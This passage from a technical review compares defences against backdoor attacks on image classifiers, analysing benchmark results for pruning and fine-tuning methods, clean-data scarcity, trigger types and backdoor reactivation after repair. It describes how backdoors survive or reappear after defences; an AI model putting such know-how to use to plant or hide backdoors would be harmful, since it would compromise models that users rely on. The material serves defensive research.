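AWM lowered accuracy by 13 points in Chai and Chen's ten-image tests on a ResNet-18 but left it unchanged in the later comparison, which is perhaps the best clue to why more backdoors survived there. Harder attacks could explain the surviving backdoors, but not the unchanged accuracy. The mask values seem to have hardly moved from 1, or to have moved in a way that batch normalisation cancelled. Either would suggest a problem with the code or the settings more than with the idea behind AWM.

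The code also came from different places. Dunnett and colleagues' survey used the BackdoorBench toolkit, which already included FT-SAM and SAU, and added AWM and RNP from their authors' repositories. *BackdoorBench* shares several authors with the FT-SAM and SAU papers, so these two methods ran in code that their own designers maintain, which may have helped them a little. ANP had no such advantage and still did much better than AWM and RNP.

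Lin and colleagues and Xu and colleagues also got much worse results with RNP than its own paper reports, so bad luck in one laboratory doesn't fully explain its failures either. Because RNP worked well for its designers but badly for three other groups, it is at least very sensitive to how people run it.

### Two broader tests

The 2024 survey is better evidence than the IMS comparison in one respect, because Dunnett and colleagues did not test a method of their own. They ran 16 defences on the same 288 attack scenarios, with ten random draws of the clean images for each setting, for a total of 122,236 experiments.

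No pruning method improved on all three of Fine-Pruning's medians, for ASR, ARR and RDR. Four came close: ANP; Channel Lipschitz Pruning (CLP); BNP, which uses batch-normalisation statistics; and NPD, which adds a small filtering layer. ANP consistently did better than AWM and RNP, two later methods designed to improve on it. Among the fine-tuning methods, only FT-SAM and SAU beat ordinary fine-tuning, and both lost some accuracy in doing so.

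Fine-Pruning, BNP and CLP all had a low median ASR but a long tail of cases in which the backdoor survived. ANP's results varied even more than Fine-Pruning's. A defender repairs one model rather than 288, so the tail matters at least as much as the median.

*BackdoorBench* reports better results for ANP, which performed relatively well on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at all five poisoning ratios against all but a few attacks. The benchmark paired 12 attacks with 16 defences on four datasets and four networks. Most defences reduced ASR without a large loss of accuracy, but for most of them the effectiveness rate fell sharply on Tiny-ImageNet. Good results on CIFAR-10, where researchers did most of the early testing of mask methods, are therefore a poor guide to performance on a dataset with 200 classes.

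The amount of clean data probably explains part of the difference in tone. *BackdoorBench* gave its fine-tuning defences 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. The 2024 survey used between 20 and 1,000 images for that dataset.

### Few clean images

In the IMS comparison, ANP's median ASR rises from 16.7% with 100 images per class to 51.4% with two, while its median ARR stays at 0.0. Wu and Wang, by contrast, found that with 50 images in total ANP still removed the backdoors but lowered the network's accuracy by about five points more than it did with 500.

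The stopping rule may account for the reversal. The survey's settings for ANP include an "accuracy ratio" of 0.1, which is probably the largest loss of accuracy that the code allows. Wu and Wang instead pruned at a fixed threshold, regardless of how much accuracy was lost. With few images, the mask ranks the channels badly, so pruning soon removes useful ones. With a fixed threshold this lowers accuracy, whereas a cap on the loss stops the pruning too early and leaves the backdoor in place. The median loss is 0.0 rather than close to the cap, perhaps because the mask values are so close together that one step of the threshold pushes the loss past the cap.

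Unlike the older masks, fine-tuning methods and IMS mainly lose accuracy when they have fewer images. FT-SAM's median ASR hardly changes with the number of images, but its accuracy loss rises from zero at 100 SPC to 19.0% at 2 SPC. SAU's accuracy loss rises from 4.5% to 23.5% over the same range.

A defender can see only one of these failures. A classifier whose accuracy falls from 94% to 77% will get about 15 of 20 held-out images right instead of 19, which is noticeable even in a sample that small. Dunnett and colleagues note that pruning methods tend to perform more consistently than fine-tuning when images are scarce. That is true for ARR, but we would also expect accuracy to stay stable if the repair had barely changed the network.

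More images do not always lower ASR. RNP's median ASR is lower at 2 SPC than at 100. Fine-Pruning's median ASR rises from 6.0% at 10 SPC to 12.4% at 100, while its accuracy loss falls from 6.2% to 0.4%. Its last step is fine-tuning, and Lin and colleagues found that fine-tuning after pruning can partly revive a backdoor. With more images, this step may restore more of both the network's accuracy and the backdoor.

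The medians also pool results from clean sets of very different sizes, since the same number of images per class gives 20 times as many images on Tiny-ImageNet as on CIFAR-10.

### Compact networks

In the 2024 survey, ANP's median ASR was noticeably higher on MobileNetV3 than on the other networks, possibly because of its perturbation budget. The survey lists a budget of 0.4 for every dataset and no exception for any network, but Wu and Wang had to halve that value on MobileNet-V2. MobileNetV3 probably has the same problem, though this is not certain because it is a later design. An automated benchmark that applies one setting everywhere could easily miss this problem.

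Compact networks also have fewer channels to spare. On CIFAR-10, IMS never marked more than 3.0% of an EfficientNet's channels as eligible for pruning, compared with up to 12.5% of a VGG's.

IMS performs worse on MobileNet. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10 with ten images per class, Dunnett and colleagues report a median ARR of 21.7% and a median ASR of 14.3%, both more than twice the figures for all cases together. With 100 images per class, these fell to 6.4% and 2.4%. On ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, the BadNets trigger still worked 90.1% of the time on a MobileNet after IMS was applied with ten images per class.

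A network's architecture matters as well as its size. CLP lost much more accuracy on EfficientNet than on other networks, and its ASR there fluctuated widely. *BackdoorBench* notes that ANP and BNP need information from batch-normalisation layers. ConvNeXt and vision transformers use a different kind of normalisation, so a defender would have to adapt the code to run either defence on them. ANP can in principle perturb weights and biases directly, as Wu and Wang did with a fully connected network, but most published results come from a different set-up.

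The attacks also vary in strength between networks. In *BackdoorBench*, SSBA, WaNet and BPP generally had a lower ASR on VGG-19 than on networks with shortcut connections, even before any repair. A low ASR on a repaired VGG may therefore be partly due to a backdoor that was already weak.

### The kind of trigger

Blended and SSBA were the hardest attacks to remove in the 2024 survey, with higher median ASRs and more variation for most methods. *BackdoorBench* also calls Blended a strong baseline for testing defences. Dunnett and colleagues say IMS needs further work on both attacks.

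Blended is surprisingly hard to remove, given that it is one of the oldest attacks and uses the same trigger for every image. ANP nearly removed it in Wu and Wang's tests but left it almost intact in Xu and colleagues', so ANP can remove it, but not reliably.

The survey groups the attacks by whether the trigger changes from image to image, and finds that most defences work better when it does. SSBA is an exception, because its trigger changes but it is among the hardest attacks to defend against. Grouping the attacks by what the attacker must control fits better. Dunnett and colleagues list Blended, LF, SIG and SSBA as similarly difficult for pruning and fine-tuning, and an attacker can plant all four by altering only the training data. The input-aware attack, BPP and WaNet require control of the training process, which should make them more powerful, but masks seem to remove them more easily.

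One possible reason is that the faint triggers of these three attacks depend on a few strongly responding channels, while a picture blended into the whole image can weakly activate many ordinary channels. This guess also fits Xu and colleagues' results, but SAU, which had trouble with WaNet, is an exception to the pattern.

Single methods can have very particular blind spots. BNP did well against BPP and was the worst of the leading methods against Blended.

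The two benchmarks give different results for BadNets. In *BackdoorBench*, most defences remove it easily. In the 2024 survey, ASR for BadNets varied widely for most methods, except FT-SAM and SAU. Dunnett and colleagues found this surprising for such a basic attack. The *BackdoorBench* overview uses one network, a ResNet-18, at a 5% poisoning ratio. The defaults of most mask methods were also chosen using BadNets on a ResNet-18, so good results there are weak evidence of how a method will perform elsewhere.

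### Few poisoned images

An attacker who poisons less of the training data gets a weaker backdoor, but the channels that carry it may also be harder to identify. RNP and TSBD both had trouble in their own papers' tests when 1% or less of the training data was poisoned. The evidence for ANP is mixed.

In the 2024 survey, changing the ratio between 1%, 5% and 10% made little difference for most methods. The clearest exception was FT-SAM, whose ASR depended strongly on the ratio. *BackdoorBench* tested ratios as low as 0.1% and found several different patterns on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

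- With CLP, ASR after the repair mostly rose with the poisoning ratio. The explanation offered is that a heavier dose of poison involves more channels, and CLP then cannot remove them all without hurting accuracy.
- With fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning, ASR rose at first and then fell sharply. For the clean-label attack CLB, the backdoored model classified 99% of the defender's images correctly at a 5% ratio, but only 92% at 10%. In the first case the loss is already close to zero, so fine-tuning has little reason to change the weights.
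- With ANP, a higher ratio could make the backdoor easier to find. Against SIG it removed 328 channels at 5% and 466 at 10%. After the repair, triggered images still formed their own cluster in the network's features at 5%, but not at 10%.

Both SIG figures are large. In Li and colleagues' test, ANP defeated the same attack by removing only 88 channels. Here it removed almost four times as many at 5%, but the triggered images were still distinguishable from clean ones.

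The two benchmarks do not really conflict. The survey's lowest poisoning ratio is 1%, and it pools results across many networks, datasets and clean-set sizes, which matter more than the ratio does. ASR after repair is also harder to compare at low ratios. If an attack with 0.1% poisoning starts with an ASR of only 50%, reducing it to 10% is a smaller achievement than reducing it from 100% to 10%.

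### Triggered images that end up in a third class

The trigger often causes errors even where ASR is low. The table gives median RDR as a percentage (lower is better), from the same comparison of 288 cases.

| Method | 2 SPC | 10 SPC | 100 SPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 65.8 | 58.5 | 56.9 |
| AWM | 87.2 | 86.6 | 82.1 |
| RNP | 90.2 | 93.3 | 89.6 |
| IMS | 38.9 | 28.5 | 21.2 |
| Fine-Pruning | 66.5 | 56.1 | 36.7 |
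| FT-SAM | 55.3 | 33.7 | 15.5 |
| SAU | 57.7 | 42.1 | 37.1 |

For a classifier that started at 94% accuracy, ANP's RDR of 56.9% with 100 images per class means that about 40% of triggered images get their true label. Its median ASR in that setting is only 16.7% and its general loss of accuracy is 0.0, which together are too small to account for the rest. Many triggered images must therefore be assigned to a class that is neither the true one nor the attacker's target. The same pattern is clearer for SAU, which has an ASR of 2.3% and an accuracy loss of 4.5% but an RDR of 37.1%.

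SAU's objective may explain this. As Dunnett and colleagues write it, the term for perturbed images penalises the class the model wrongly chose but doesn't reward the right one, so the model can satisfy it with a different mistake. IMS has a term that trains the repaired network to match, on the perturbed image, its original prediction for the clean one, which is much closer to what RDR measures. IMS's RDR is the lowest in the table at 2 and 10 SPC. At 100 SPC, FT-SAM's is lower, although FT-SAM uses no perturbed images.

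Recovery seems to be harder when there are more classes. In *BackdoorBench*, the share of triggered images that received neither the target label nor their own rose with the number of classes, from CIFAR-10 to GTSRB, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Some of this is ordinary error. A ResNet-18 without a backdoor classifies only 57.8% of Tiny-ImageNet correctly, so the share would be about 42% there even after a perfect repair. GTSRB is stronger evidence, because its share is higher than CIFAR-10's even though its clean accuracy is also higher (98.1% against 93.7%). RDR, which corrects for clean accuracy, also tended to get worse from CIFAR-10 to GTSRB to Tiny-ImageNet in the 2024 survey, with CLP and SAU as exceptions.

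An RDR of zero may be unattainable for some attacks. Blended overlays a second picture on the whole image, and SIG overlays a stripe pattern. Both obscure detail the network uses to classify the image, so even a model that never had a backdoor would probably lose some accuracy. Testing a clean model on the same triggered images would show how much. Without that figure, the poor recovery from Blended and SIG can't be attributed entirely to the backdoor.

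For a long time few researchers looked at recovery, which is how many triggered images get their true labels back. SAU was the only defence in the 2024 survey whose paper had reported it.

### Suppressed or gone

A low attack success rate (ASR) shows that the original trigger has stopped working, but the backdoor may still be in the network. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) found that an attacker can sometimes reactivate a backdoor after a defence has suppressed it.

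Dunnett and colleagues tested IMS, FT-SAM and SAU for this weakness on GTSRB, using five attacks, two networks and 100 clean images per class. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) after reactivation.

| Attack | Network | IMS | SAU | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | ResNet | 61.4% | 0.4% | 58.5% |
| BadNets | MobileNet | 78.2% | 44.1% | 58.0% |
| BPP | ResNet | 19.1% | 41.6% | 43.8% |
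| BPP | MobileNet | 28.3% | 26.5% | 44.1% |
| Input-aware | ResNet | 44.2% | 22.8% | 73.9% |
| Input-aware | MobileNet | 37.9% | 22.9% | 51.0% |
| SSBA | ResNet | 98.2% | 70.7% | 84.3% |
| SSBA | MobileNet | 94.4% | 67.3% | 94.5% |
| WaNet | ResNet | 91.6% | 63.9% | 49.9% |
| WaNet | MobileNet | 51.0% | 43.2% | 52.8% |

With IMS, ASR after reactivation ranges from 19% to 98%. Dunnett and colleagues write that it stays below 50% in half of the cases, but in their results it does so in four of ten. SAU keeps it below 50% in seven and FT-SAM in three. The averages are 60.4% for IMS, 40.3% for SAU and 61.1% for FT-SAM, so pruning channels protects no better here than fine-tuning.

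The ordinary test gives a very different result. On GTSRB MobileNets repaired with the same number of images, IMS had median ASRs of 0.5% for BadNets, 0.2% for BPP and 0.1% for the input-aware attack. Anyone who looked only at those numbers would conclude that all three backdoors had been removed.

SAU's lead shrinks when the measure is whether images get their true labels. Average RDR after reactivation is 69.0% for IMS, 66.8% for SAU and 64.7% for FT-SAM. (The caption to these results describes a higher RDR as better, which contradicts the paper's own definition.)

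It is unclear how much of this comes from the original backdoor, because the experiment has no model that was clean from the start, and an attacker might achieve some of the same effect on such a model. Dunnett and colleagues also did not include ANP, AWM or RNP. ANP removes its channels outright, while AWM leaves some of them partly active, so the two might differ, but nobody can tell from these figures.

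Repairing a network before the user's last round of training carries a related risk. People often download a pretrained network and fine-tune it for their own task, and an attacker can prepare a backdoor that stays dormant until they do. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina et al., 2026) reports that standard defences, including Fine-Pruning, do not reliably remove such a backdoor, and that it can reappear after harmless fine-tuning. The seven defences tested did not include ANP, AWM, RNP or IMS, which all look for a backdoor that is already active in the network they are given.
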